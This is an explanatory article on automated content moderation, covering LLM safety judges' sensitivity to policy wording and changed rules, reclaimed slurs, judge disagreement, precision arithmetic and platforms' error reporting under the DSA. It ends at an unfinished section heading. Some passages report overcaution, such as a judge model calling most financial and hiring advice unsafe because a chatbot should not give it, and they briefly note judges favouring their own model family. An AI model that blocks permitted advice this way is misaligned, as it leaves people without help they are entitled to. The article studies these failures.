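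Inconsistency between runs is a stronger complaint. Two identical runs of GPT-5.6-sol gave different results 6.3% of the time. A customer could lose an account on one run that they would have kept on another, and this matters to them even though the policy's wording didn't cause it.

Some verdict changes correct an error. In one case, a judge called an agent's conduct unsafe on every run, even though the agent had properly refused a plainly illegal request. The verdict changed to "safe", the correct answer, only when the researchers moved a policy exception that had nothing to do with the case.

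*Content Moderation by LLM* (2024) argues that LLMs can help more with tasks such as separating hard cases from easy ones than with raising accuracy. Instability under rewording would be a poor way to find the hard cases, because Haiku's excess flip rate was 3.3% on clear cases and 4.0% on ambiguous ones, and DeepSeek's was slightly higher on the clear cases.

### Changing what the policy forbids

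A lenient policy still matches a model's training on which subjects are dangerous. *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested policies that contradict that training. It measured steerability, which is how far a judge's verdicts follow a changed policy rather than the judge's own training. The 13 judges included general models such as GPT-5.2 and three specialised safety models.

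Under the ordinary policy, a chatbot request was unsafe if it was severe in one of five categories, such as self-harm or sexual content, and neutral information was safe. Under one altered policy, everything about self-harm was safe and everything about sex was unsafe. Under another, any mention of the five subjects was unsafe, so a judge following it should reject even a question about where to find help with self-harm.

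On 779 requests in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, the altered policies should have changed more than 15% of the verdicts. The judges changed about 5% on average. In a batch of 1,000 requests, that would be about 50 changes where the new policy called for more than 150. Some of the 50 could even be wrong, since the measure counts every change:

$$\text{Steer}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{f_j(x_i \mid s') \neq f_j(x_i \mid s)\}$$

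Here $f_j(x_i \mid s)$ is judge $j$'s verdict on request $x_i$ under policy $s$, $s'$ is the altered policy, and the sum counts the requests on which the two verdicts differ.

With the policy removed and no definition of "unsafe" in the prompt, the judges were about as accurate under the ordinary policy as they were with it, presumably because that policy resembles what they had learned in training. A judge can therefore do well on a conventional test without using the policy in its prompt.

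Alloula and colleagues also tried a policy under which only ball sports were unsafe. Most judges were right more than 95% of the time on texts about sport and other harmless subjects, so the failure wasn't a general inability to follow odd instructions. Some had trouble applying the policy to truly dangerous requests, which it permits because they don't mention sport. The Claude models and Cohere's small Tiny Aya got 15% to 45% of these wrong. Two of the three specialised models, Llama Guard 4 and NVIDIA's Nemotron Safety Guard, also did badly in the sports tests. The researchers don't list the third, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, among the failures, which fits its training to apply whatever policy it receives.

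The judges became much more steerable when the researchers removed the word "unsafe" and any other mention of safety. When the judges were asked to sort requests into classes "1" and "2", defined by the same altered rules, they changed more than twice as many verdicts. Under the policy that reversed the treatment of self-harm and sex, their accuracy on the multilingual requests rose from 57.5% to 68.1%, where guessing would give 50%.

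Neutral labels are not a reliable fix, however. They cut accuracy from 68.4% to 49.4% when the judges assessed chatbots' answers to the multilingual requests under the stricter policy. The relabelled prompt also stated which class applied to each subject, whereas the original described levels of severity, so clearer instructions may explain part of the gain where the new labels did help. They probably don't explain all of it, because the two prompts gave similar accuracy under the ordinary policy.

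Judges changed up to 71% of their verdicts in Weng and colleagues' study but only about 5% in Alloula and colleagues' study. Part of the gap comes from the choice of cases. Weng and colleagues deliberately included many ambiguous cases, which make up about 10% of ASSEBench but half of their sample from it. They also counted how many verdicts changed and in which direction, but didn't set how many should have changed, and DeepSeek's 70.5% may well be too many.

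But the studies partly conflict, since both tested changes in strictness. In one, judges followed a strict policy of choosing "unsafe" when in doubt, while in the other, they mostly did not follow a policy of rejecting plainly harmless requests. It would explain both results if the policy decides doubtful cases and training decides those that look clear to the model. That would suit a platform whose rules resemble an AI developer's, but it would be a problem for a recovery forum that allows frank talk about self-harm, or a children's website that bans even neutral mentions of sex.

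The two studies also differ over rewording. Alloula and colleagues tried three paraphrases of their prompt and found that most judges' accuracy stayed the same. This doesn't rule out the flipped verdicts that Weng and colleagues measured, because a judge's accuracy stays the same if rewording corrects one verdict and makes another wrong.

GPT-5.2 was among the judges that adapted best, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among those that adapted worst. How well a judge adapted had no clear relation to its accuracy under the ordinary policy, so a company with unusual rules can't choose a judge by that accuracy score alone.

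### Reclaimed slurs

Some communities reclaim slurs aimed at them as terms of pride or affection, and moderation systems have long mistaken this for abuse. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested whether models can tell reclaimed uses from derogatory ones in 300 social media posts, 100 for each of three slurs (one racial, one homophobic and one misogynistic). At least five members of the relevant community labelled each post as reclaimed or derogatory, assuming that its author belonged to the group. The paper tested four general models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and a model called WildChat) and four built for moderation (OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard), with Perspective API as an older baseline.

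Llama Guard 3's enforcement differs from its written policy, which prohibits hate that "demeans or dehumanizes people" on the basis of characteristics such as race. A gay man's affectionate use of a slur for his friends does neither, so the policy as written does not prohibit it. But Llama Guard 3 flagged posts with racial and homophobic slurs at high rates even when community members considered the use reclaimed. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post in the set.

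To compare systems with people, Chance and Chang used Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_a - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Kappa compares how often two sets of labels agree ($p_a$) with how often they would agree by chance ($p_e$). A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Across all three slurs, the systems scored between −0.10 and 0.30 against the majority of community annotators. They did best on the misogynistic slur. On the racial slur, nearly every system scored below zero, and the highest score was 0.04, from Llama 3.1. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so a system could have reached that accuracy by labelling every post "reclaimed". Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation were more accurate than that, and only after the researchers added explanations to the prompt.

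These explanations, which defined reclaimed and derogatory use, raised F1 for GPT-4o, Gemma 2, ShieldGemma and Omni-Moderation, and lowered it for Llama 3.1 and WildChat. ShieldGemma's F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.64 after the researchers added a sentence to its policy saying that reclaimed language is not a violation. Chance and Chang attribute this to a general lowering of its scores, which also makes it more likely to miss real abuse. But its average score fell more for reclaimed posts (by 0.13) than for derogatory ones (by 0.06), so the sentence may have slightly improved its ability to tell them apart.

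When the prompt included the definitions, the models' written reasons changed more than their verdicts. The models repeated words from the definitions, such as "camaraderie" and "low opinion", but did not necessarily apply the policy's distinction. "Reclamatory", also from the prompt, became one of the most characteristic terms in their explanations of why a post was derogatory.

The models in the audit date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do much better. The comparison is also unfair to some of the specialised systems. Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard can't label a slur as reclaimed, so the researchers counted any warning as "derogatory". WildGuard was also built to screen requests to chatbots, not standalone posts. But a platform that used it as a general hate-speech filter would get the result Chance and Chang found.

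### When judges disagree with each other

If models fill gaps in a policy from their training, models with different training should fill them differently. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) gave six LLM judges, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, the same chatbot responses to about 350 questions. Most questions were requests for advice or decisions in areas such as finance, hiring and visas, and the rest concerned violence, self-harm or crime. Each judge answered six yes-or-no questions about every response, including whether it was safe, whether it refused the request and whether it gave warnings.

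On the advice questions, the judges agreed about safety no more than they would by chance. In English, pairs of judges gave the same answer 74% of the time, but most judges called nearly everything safe, so they would often agree even if they had quite different ideas of what is unsafe. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance like kappa but works for more than two judges, was −0.04. Haiku was the exception, calling most of the advice unsafe on the ground that a chatbot shouldn't give it. On violence and crime, alpha for safety was much higher, between 0.42 and 0.61 depending on the language, and the judges agreed best on whether the chatbot had refused (0.89 or higher).

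Haiku's position is reasonable, and so is the opposite one. The judges had to decide whether a response was safe, but their instructions didn't specify whether a chatbot may estimate someone's credit score, so each judge applied its own rule. A more detailed policy would probably reduce this kind of disagreement. It might not fix individual lapses, such as when Gemini called a response unsafe in Hindi because it lacked a warning, but called the English original safe even though it had no warning either.

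Some developers have several models judge each case and take the majority verdict, partly because a single judge may favour answers from its own model family. Such a jury should help with the wording problem. Weng and colleagues found that different models changed their verdicts on mostly different cases, so if moving an exception changed one model's verdict, the others would usually outvote it. A jury helps less when the models interpret the rule differently. The verdict on the credit score would then depend on which models the company chose, and none of them would be applying a rule the company wrote.

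### "Rules by the millions"

Legal scholars distinguish rules, such as "don't exceed 50 kilometres an hour", from standards, such as "drive at a safe speed", which leave more to the judgment of whoever applies them. *Bending the Rules* (Keydar, Mor and colleagues, 2026) uses this distinction to describe a paradox in Facebook's treatment of hate speech. Facebook's written policy has become increasingly rule-like, while its AI enforcement seems to work more like a standard.

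They say such systems produce "rules by the millions", networks of tiny rules that escape normal oversight. The invented website's model might remove an offer of an asthma inhaler but allow an offer of hay fever tablets unless the post mentions a price or the account is new. Each combination works like a rule, but nobody wrote it, voted on it or published it. A regulator who reads the website's policy learns little about these distinctions, and a user can't know about them in advance.

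A model that enforces a policy flexibly, by weighing context, could improve on rigid rules like those Facebook used in 2019. Verdict's *Why Facebook's Hate-Speech Policy Makes So Little Sense* (2019) argued that those rules censored too much harmless speech and too little dangerous speech, and that good decisions usually need a person who knows the language, culture and place. However, the results on reclaimed slurs suggest that the models of 2024 often lacked the necessary knowledge of the community.

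Keydar and colleagues' description fits trained classifiers best, since they never receive the policy. With policy-as-prompt, the policy text somewhat influences the verdicts, as the change from strict to lenient showed, but its influence is weak where it contradicts the model's training.

*It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* points to a further limit on a platform's policy. A model puts its developer's instructions before those of the companies and people who use it. Even a firm rule in a platform's prompt therefore ranks below instructions that the platform didn't write and may not be able to see.

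The authors also worry that volunteers in self-moderating communities who hand the work to a model will lose practice in applying their own rules, and may start rewriting the rules so that the model misreads them less often. They conclude that models should only assist human decisions, because a model can't take responsibility for a mistake. The paper relies on earlier research and includes no new measurements, so it doesn't show how often any of this happens.

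### Human reviewers, precedents and reliability cards

Human reviewers don't apply policies perfectly either. The reclaimed-slur collection includes every annotator's label instead of a single correct answer, because members of the same community often disagreed. On standard tests, strong LLMs often match people's judgements as well as people match each other's, according to Alloula and colleagues' review of earlier work. It would therefore be fairer to compare the kappa of 0.30 with one community member's agreement with the others than with a perfect score.

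Neither of the policy experiments provides that kind of benchmark. Weng and colleagues asked people whether two policies meant the same thing, but did not ask them to judge the cases under both. Alloula and colleagues worked out the correct answers under their altered policies from existing labels, without asking reviewers to apply those policies. Tired reviewers might also reverse a few per cent of their verdicts after a rewording. They seem less likely to ignore two thirds of a policy change, but this would need testing.

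A company can also constrain the model with past decisions. *CaseLaw* (Lu, Li et al., 2026) describes such a system from Xiaohongshu, the Chinese social network known abroad as RedNote. One model reduces each post to a short structured summary that keeps the most suspicious phrases word for word. The system then finds the 16 most similar posts in a library of 40,000 decided cases. Each case that is similar enough to the new post counts as one vote for its own label. A fairly loose match is enough for cases of obvious violations, but cases of subtle ones must match closely, which protects harmless posts. If no case qualifies, the system sends the post to a person.

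On the invented website, suppose nine of the 16 nearest cases are similar enough to the inhaler post to count in the vote. If six of them were violations and three were permitted, the system removes the post. Staff can change the policy by relabeling the affected cases, without changing the models.

The researchers tested this on 50,000 posts about conflict between men and women, which expert moderators had sorted into four levels of risk. A policy change gave 10,000 of the posts a new label.

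| Method | Precision / recall before | Precision / recall after |
|---|---|---|
| CaseLaw | 84.6% / 83.9% | 82.9% / 82.8% |
| Fine-tuned model | 77.2% / 76.6% | 65.1% / 65.6% |
| Policy in the prompt, no examples | 49.8% / 49.8% | 45.9% / 46.1% |

These are averages over the four risk levels. CaseLaw lost very little accuracy, but its library received the new labels, while a rival method that showed the model similar past cases had to keep the old ones. The old labels caused part of the rival's decline after the change. Xiaohongshu also needed people to produce the new labels, so the method avoids retraining but not relabelling, which is the slow part of the process at Meta. The weak result for policy-as-prompt comes from one mid-sized open model on one subtle subject, so it is weak evidence about the best current models.

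CaseLaw partly answers Keydar and colleagues. Its effective policy still consists of thousands of small decisions, but staff can look each one up, see the recorded reason and correct it. A user could in principle learn which earlier cases led to a removal. However, the system no longer uses the written policy directly to make decisions, so if moderators misread the policy when they label the library, the system will repeat their mistake.

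For judges that do read the policy, Weng and colleagues propose that developers publish a "Judge Card" listing how a model did on each of their tests. The card also combines the results in a single score:

$$\text{PIS} = \max\left(0,\ 1 - 5\left(0.4\,\Delta + 0.3\,(1 - R) + 0.3\,U\right)\right)$$

$\Delta$ is the excess flip rate for equivalent rewrites, set to zero if negative. $R$ is the share of strict-to-lenient changes that went the right way, and $U$ is the share of flips that came from equivalent rewrites on clear cases. A perfect judge scores 1.

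The separate entries are more useful than the combined score. GPT-5.6-sol scores 0.54 and the cheaper GPT-5.4-mini scores 0.70, although wording had less effect on the larger model. All of GPT-5.6-sol's penalty comes from $U$, which seems to include ordinary noise. The researchers also chose the weights without checking them against real enforcement errors.

A card for one policy may not apply to another. Of the four cheaper judges, GPT-5.4-mini was the least sensitive to rewording under the original policy, but the most sensitive when Weng and colleagues repeated the test with a different one. A platform would therefore need to run the test on its own rules. At eight calls per case, 200 cases would take only 1,600 calls. Checking that the rewrites are equivalent would take more work, since the test policy had six points and Meta's has more than 26,000 words.

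## How often platforms' automated enforcement is wrong

A model can judge 99 posts out of 100 correctly and still be wrong about most of the posts it removes, because violations are rare. Suppose users write one billion posts and 0.1% of them, or one million, break a rule. If an automated system catches 90% of these violations and wrongly flags 0.5% of the permitted posts, it makes 900,000 correct flags and 4,995,000 wrong ones, so about 15% of its flags are right.

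The system's accuracy, meaning the share of all its verdicts that are right, is still 99.5%. A system that never flagged anything would score 99.9%. Precision, the share of flags that are right, is therefore a better measure of what users experience. It depends on the prevalence of violations ($\pi$), the recall ($R$) and the false positive rate ($F$), which is the share of permitted posts that the system flags:

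$$\text{Precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}$$

If engineers cut $F$ from 0.5% to 0.01% without losing recall, the number of wrong flags falls to 99,900 and precision rises to 90%. The 0.1% prevalence in this example is realistic for a single rule. In the second quarter of 2026, Meta estimated that violent and graphic content made up 0.20–0.21% of views on Facebook and 0.14–0.15% on Instagram.

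The same model has much higher precision on posts that another system has already flagged. Suppose a second system with the same error rates checks only the 5.9 million flagged posts, and its errors are independent of the first system's. It correctly confirms 810,000 violations and wrongly confirms 24,975 permitted posts, so its precision is 97%. A company that quotes a figure like 97% may be describing an excellent model, or an ordinary one that checks only posts where violations are common.

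### Moving the threshold

The invented figures below show how moving the threshold might trade one kind of error for the other across the same billion posts.

| Threshold | Violations caught | Violations missed | Permitted posts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 970,000 | 30,000 | 19,980,000 | 5% |
| 0.80 | 900,000 | 100,000 | 4,995,000 | 15% |
| 0.95 | 700,000 | 300,000 | 499,500 | 58% |
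| 0.99 | 450,000 | 550,000 | 49,950 | 90% |

At the highest threshold, precision reaches 90%, but the system misses more than half of the violations. Whether that is a good bargain depends on the rule. Let $p$ be the probability that a post is a violation, $c_w$ the harm of wrongly removing a permitted post, and $c_m$ the harm of leaving a violation up. Removing the post does an expected harm of $(1-p)c_w$, and leaving it does $p\,c_m$, so the platform should remove it when

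$$p > \frac{c_w}{c_w + c_m}$$

If missing a credible death threat is nine times as bad as removing a harmless post, the platform should remove a post once the probability that it is a threat reaches 10%. For mild rudeness during a political argument, a wrongful removal might be nine times as bad as a missed violation, in which case the threshold should be 90%. A rise in wrongful removals may therefore reflect a change in how the platform weighs these harms rather than a worse model.

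### YouTube and Facebook without reviewers in 2020

In March 2020, YouTube sent most of its reviewers home because of the pandemic. It let its classifiers remove more videos without human review instead of limiting removals to what the remaining staff had time to check. That August, YouTube said it had accepted lower accuracy to catch as many violations as possible.

| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
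|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | about 166,000 | about 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated on appeal | about 41,000 | about 160,000 |

Removals and appeals both nearly doubled, so uploaders were hardly more likely to contest a removal. But YouTube reversed about half of the contested removals, up from a quarter. Reinstated videos rose from 0.7% of removals to 1.4%, which is a minimum for the share of wrongful removals, since most uploaders never appealed. The two periods aren't fully comparable, because YouTube had also assigned extra staff to appeals and people were using the site differently during lockdown. By September the company was bringing reviewers back.

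Facebook also sent its reviewers home, but its automation couldn't replace them in every policy area. Between the same two quarters, the number of posts it acted on for suicide and self-injury fell from 1.7 million to 911,000 on Facebook and from 1.3 million to 275,000 on Instagram. The number it acted on for hate speech on Facebook rose from 9.6 million to 22.5 million, partly because the company had extended automated detection to more languages. With few reviewers available, Facebook couldn't always offer appeals, so it had less evidence of its own wrongful removals.

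These numbers show that losing reviewers can raise either kind of error, depending on what the remaining software does with doubtful posts. They don't predict what would happen if a platform dismissed its reviewers now, because the classifiers of 2020 were far weaker than today's language models.

### Meta's error figures since January 2025

In January 2025, Joel Kaplan complained that Meta's enforcement made "too many mistakes". Meta had removed millions of posts a day the previous month, and he estimated that one or two in every ten removals might have been wrong, which would mean a precision of 80–90%. Meta began scanning for fewer kinds of violation and raised the confidence threshold for removing a post.

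Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports that Meta halved its enforcement mistakes in the first quarter of 2025, while violent content, bullying and harassment increased on Facebook. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) states that by August the company had cut enforcement mistakes in the United States by more than 75%.

A company can also make fewer mistakes by removing fewer posts. If it removes 75% fewer and one in ten removals is still wrong, the number of mistakes also falls by 75%, even though its judgement hasn't improved. Something like this may have happened at Meta. Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati's *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed* (2026), a Danish government study of platforms' reports, cites research by Digitalt Ansvar that found a 74% drop in moderation on Instagram in the EU during 2025.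 Meta's claim covers a different region, but Meta had changed its approach to moderation in both.

Precision doesn't have this weakness, and Meta began publishing global figures for it in the third quarter of 2025. The trade site Social Media Today reported that it was then above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram. By the end of June 2026, it averaged around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. These figures are better than most of Kaplan's range, but the improvement is much smaller than "75% fewer mistakes" might suggest.

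Meta estimated that it still made at least 36.5 million false positives on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025, according to The Post Millennial's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement mistakes*. That is more than half a million wrongful removals a day across the two platforms. Meta prefers to say that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content posted. This is also true, but the percentage would look small even if most removals were wrong, because Meta removes less than 1% of content.

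To estimate precision, people at Meta label samples of content the company has already removed. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that two people may label the same item, with a third to settle disagreements. The measure covers most enforcement under the Community Standards, but it combines decisions by software with decisions by reviewers, so it can't show which of them makes more mistakes. It also leaves out violations that Meta missed.

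An overall precision figure can hide poor performance on an important rule. Meta acts on hundreds of millions of spam posts a quarter on Facebook, but on fewer than 10 million posts for violence and incitement, according to Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025). If it removed 300 million spam posts with 95% precision and 8 million violent posts with 60% precision, overall precision would be 94%, even though 3.2 million of the 8 million removals for violence would be wrong. Meta avoids this problem in its estimate of false positives by calculating them separately for each kind of harm and adding up the results, but its overall precision figure still mostly reflects the kinds of content it removes most.

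### Meta's comparison of models with people

Meta's main evidence for replacing reviewers is a comparison between its AI systems and people. In a November 2026 statement to the Guardian, the company said its newer systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and found 10% more actual violations. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes this statement alongside complaints from Meta employees. Meta attributed the numbers to its "latest tests", but The Decoder had reported the same figures in June.

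If both results come from the same cases, they are good evidence that the models are better than the reviewers at telling violations from permitted posts, because moving a threshold can't both reduce wrongful removals and increase correct ones. The improvement is modest, however. Even if it applied to every removal Meta made in the third quarter of 2025, a 13% cut would still leave about 46 million wrongful removals.

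Meta has also reported larger gains in particular policy areas, all from early tests. Its systems caught more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as reviewers did, while the rate of mistakes fell by over 60%. Another system stopped 5,000 attempts a day to steal login details, none of which existing review teams had caught. User reports of accounts impersonating well-known people fell by 80%.

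The result on sexual solicitation is the most informative because it covers both missed violations and false positives. The scam figure doesn't include false positives, so it's unclear how many honest messages the system also stopped. Fewer reports of impersonation could mean that Meta removed impostors sooner, but the drop doesn't measure whether it also removed people who share a celebrity's name. A system that scans everything may find more violations than reviewers who see only a queue, even if it judges individual posts no better.

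Meta hasn't published the sample sizes or the original error rates, so the 60% cut could be a drop from 10% to 4% or from 1% to 0.4%. Meta also hasn't said whether the people in the 13% comparison were outside contractors or its own specialists, or which languages and policies the average covers. Nor has it said who decided the right answer when the model and the reviewer disagreed. If specialists decided, a contractor's reasonable but different reading of the policy would count as a mistake.

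The missing breakdown matters because the employees complain about particular failures rather than the average. They told the Guardian that the systems handle nuance poorly, especially outside English, and take down posts that should stay up. Meta's average and these complaints could both be right. If mistakes fell by 20% in the languages that had accounted for 90% of them and rose by 50% in the rest, the total would still fall by 13%.

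The co-chairs of Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews some of the company's decisions, hope the new models will bring several benefits, including better protection against wrongful removals. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues say this depends on the plans living up to their goals.

### Error rates under the Digital Services Act

According to the European Commission, which supervises the largest platforms under the DSA, platforms in the EU must report the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation. Reports covering the second half of 2025 were the first to use a common template. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compiles the results for the eight largest social media platforms in the EU. The last column of the table is calculated from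 the paper's figures.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violations among the items measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | under 1% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | under 2% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | 3–10% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | about 75% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | impossible |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | about 96% |
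| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | about 75% |
| YouTube (users' posts) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | about 1% |
| YouTube (advertisements) | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% | about 59% |

At first sight, X has the best system and YouTube has one that misses almost every violation. But the platforms can't all have measured the same thing. If accuracy ($A$), precision ($P$) and recall ($R$) come from one set of items, they determine what share of those items, $s$, were violations. The missed violations make up $s(1-R)$ of all items and the wrong flags make up $sR(1-P)/P$. Together they must equal the overall error, $1-A$, which gives

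$$s = \frac{1-A}{1 + R/P - 2R}$$

For TikTok, $s$ is about 96%. Nearly all posts on TikTok are permitted, so TikTok must have measured its system mainly on material already identified as violating. Social Media Today reported that TikTok's automation acted on 93.8% of violating content without human review, which is identical to TikTok's figure for recall. TikTok probably entered the automation share as its recall. A "miss" would then be a post that a person removed, and violations that everyone overlooked wouldn't count.

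Facebook's 52% may therefore reflect a stricter test than TikTok's 93.8%, rather than a worse system. Facebook's figures imply that violations were rare among the items measured, as they are on the platform. Snapchat's figures can't all describe the same set of items, because that set would have to contain more violations than items. Snapchat may have used separate samples or averaged results from different countries. YouTube gave ranges where the template asked for single values. Its recall for users' posts is so low that YouTube probably divided by something other than the number of violations.

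The change of template also makes TikTok's results hard to compare over time. For the first half of 2025, TikTok (2025) reported 27.8 million removals and an accuracy of 99.2%. Its next report gave about 112 million removals and an accuracy of 91.8%, the figure in the table. The later total included comments for the first time, and the definition of "accuracy" may have changed, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that TikTok's moderation got worse.

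Even high precision leaves many errors at this scale. If TikTok's 97.6% applies to the roughly 105 million removals it automated in those six months, about 2.5 million of them were wrong. Worldwide, TikTok restored 8.4 million of the 175 million videos it removed in the last quarter of 2025, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*. That is 4.8%, twice the 2.4% error rate its precision implies, although the worldwide count covers only videos and includes removals by people. TikTok automated 87% of its video removals that quarter and about 97% the next.

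In the EU, the automated share of TikTok's removals rose only slightly, to 94.1% in the first half of 2026. Shopifreaks' *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (2026) adds that the company had 3,738 moderators for the region, down from 6,354 in October 2024.

The consequences of an error also vary by platform. Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati found that 89% of YouTube's actions were content removals, while TikTok and Pinterest most often limited who could see a post. Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and X mainly restricted or suspended accounts. A 3% error rate is much more serious when users lose their accounts than when fewer people see their posts.

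Readers also can't reliably compare error rates for one type of violation, because the platforms put about 240 million decisions in unclear "other" categories, including 91% of Snapchat's and 70% of Facebook's. These categories also seem to make it harder to compare the volume of decisions in areas such as scams or the protection of minors, which the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports* says the template makes easy.

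### The EU's database of decisions

The DSA also requires platforms to send a record of each restriction and the reason for it to a public database. These records ought to provide a check on the summary reports. The eight platforms submitted 630 million records for the second half of 2025, and each record has separate fields for whether software detected the content and whether software made the decision. *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026) used these fields, among others, to audit moderation around an election.

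Trujillo and colleagues compared the records with the platforms' own reports and found large gaps. YouTube reported taking about 30 million actions on its own initiative against users' posts for breaking its terms, but the database contained only 170,000. LinkedIn reported 4 million and submitted 150,000. X reported nearly 21 million and submitted none. The counts for Facebook, Instagram and Pinterest roughly matched.

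The records on automation are even less reliable. TikTok marked 91% of its decisions as fully automated, close to the figure in its own report. Facebook and Instagram marked none that way, although Meta describes extensive automation in its reports. X recorded nearly all its decisions as manual, yet made them on the day the content appeared, which Trujillo and colleagues call implausible. Pinterest marked 99% of its decisions as partly automated in the database, but its report described a very high share as fully automated. Nobody can tell from these records what share of moderation in Europe is automated, except perhaps at TikTok.

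The database would be little help in measuring error rates even if every platform filled it in correctly. It describes each decision but doesn't include the post itself, so outsiders can't check whether the decision was right. A platform could wrongly remove a million posts and still appear fully compliant if it reported each removal promptly and completely.

### Errors by language

The DSA requires the largest platforms to break down their accuracy figures by official EU language. Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 languages, while X covered seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave figures by country instead, and Pinterest didn't break its figures down by language or country. Snapchat explained that it doesn't generally track the language of content. A figure for Belgium combines Dutch, French, German and the other languages people use there, so a classifier that works badly in one of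 them could still look adequate. The rule also leaves out languages without official EU status, such as Arabic and Turkish, which millions of people in the EU speak.

Meta published accuracy figures for all 24 official languages, but Facebook and Instagram together list moderators for only 23. They list 2,961 moderators who speak Spanish, three who speak Estonian, two who speak Latvian and one who speaks Maltese. Meta may use other staff to label its test samples. If it doesn't, its error rate for Maltese depends on one person's reading of the policy, with no colleague to catch mistakes.

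Older evidence from Meta shows how often automated enforcement can be wrong in a single language. In 2021 Politico reported that Meta's systems for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic content 77% of the time, a leaked statistic that York and McSherry recalled in July 2026. This most likely means that 77% of the deletions were wrong, not that Facebook deleted 77% of harmless Arabic posts. A system that looks for something very rare can easily get such a result, as in the billion-post example.

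The consultancy BSR, which Meta hired to examine its conduct during the fighting in Israel and Gaza in May 2021, found that Meta had removed too many posts in Arabic and too few in Hebrew. One reason was that Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none for Hebrew. If Meta had averaged its error rates across the two languages, the excess in one could have hidden the shortfall in the other.

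### Software faults

Some wrongful removals result from software faults rather than misjudgements. In July 2026, the chat service Discord disclosed a bug in its safety systems that may have led to around 8,200 wrongful bans since May (Washenko, 2026, *A bug in Discord's safety systems incorrectly banned accounts since May*). A misjudgement is a wrong conclusion about a post, whereas a software fault may prevent the system from considering the post properly, or cause other software to act on the wrong account after the model has reached the right conclusion.

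A clearer policy or a better model should reduce misjudgements, but neither would fix a technical fault, such as a program that sends bans to the wrong accounts. Once engineers have found a fault, they can usually trace the affected accounts and restore them together. Misjudgements are harder to correct because they are scattered through millions of ordinary decisions, and someone has to reconsider each one.

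A fault that causes few wrongful bans may take longer to find. Discord's bug caused over a hundred a day, and complaints about them could easily go unnoticed among the normal complaints of a large service. Tests of the model before launch wouldn't reveal a fault elsewhere in the system. Regular checks on completed bans could, but only if someone asked why the wrong ones had happened. If a fault caused 1% of a platform's bans, a sample of 500 bans would contain about five of them, and a reviewer who recorded only "wrong decision" would add them to the model's errors. Meta's bug in late 2025 was easier to spot because it more than doubled the number of false positives.

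### What a random sample would measure

A platform could answer most of these questions by taking a random sample of all posts, including those it left up. Trained people would judge each post without knowing what the software had decided. This would give the precision, recall and false positive rate for the same posts. If the platform also had its ordinary reviewers judge those posts under normal working conditions, it could compare people and models fairly. It could report the results by language and count automated decisions separately from human ones.

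Platforms mostly check what they have removed, probably because estimating what they missed takes far more reviewing. In the billion-post example, reviewers could estimate precision to within about two percentage points by checking 1,000 flagged posts. But the 994 million unflagged posts contain only 100,000 violations, so reviewers would expect to find about one violation in every 10,000 posts they read.

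Violations were much more common on Bluesky, but Majumdar and colleagues' random sample still included only about 27. With so few cases, Gemini's true recall there could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 81%.

Platforms can reduce the cost by sampling more heavily where violations are likely, such as among posts the model scored just below the threshold, and then weighting the results to represent all posts. They would still need to check some posts with very low scores, because posts that use a new slang term for a drug might always score near zero, and a sample of borderline cases would never include them.

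The people who label the sample need checking too. On Instagram, the measured prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025, and Meta attributed the apparent increase to better reviewer training and review procedures. If training can change a result that much, a platform should publish how often its labellers disagree, because an error rate of 2% means little if two careful reviewers disagree on 5% of the same posts.

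Meta uses labelled samples to estimate the prevalence of violations, which gives it some information about what its systems miss. It now plans to use AI for part of that measurement. This would allow much larger samples, but any violation that both the enforcing model and the measuring model miss will stay up and be left out of Meta's prevalence figure.

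## How AI companies police the use of their models

To enforce its usage policy, an AI company has to check individual messages and also look for patterns across an account. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to improve the wording of an email from a bank. A week later, the same user asks for a web page that resembles the bank's login screen, and then for replies to reassure customers who suspect fraud. A bank employee preparing a training course could make any of these requests, but together they look like preparation for a scam.

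### From a refusal to a ban

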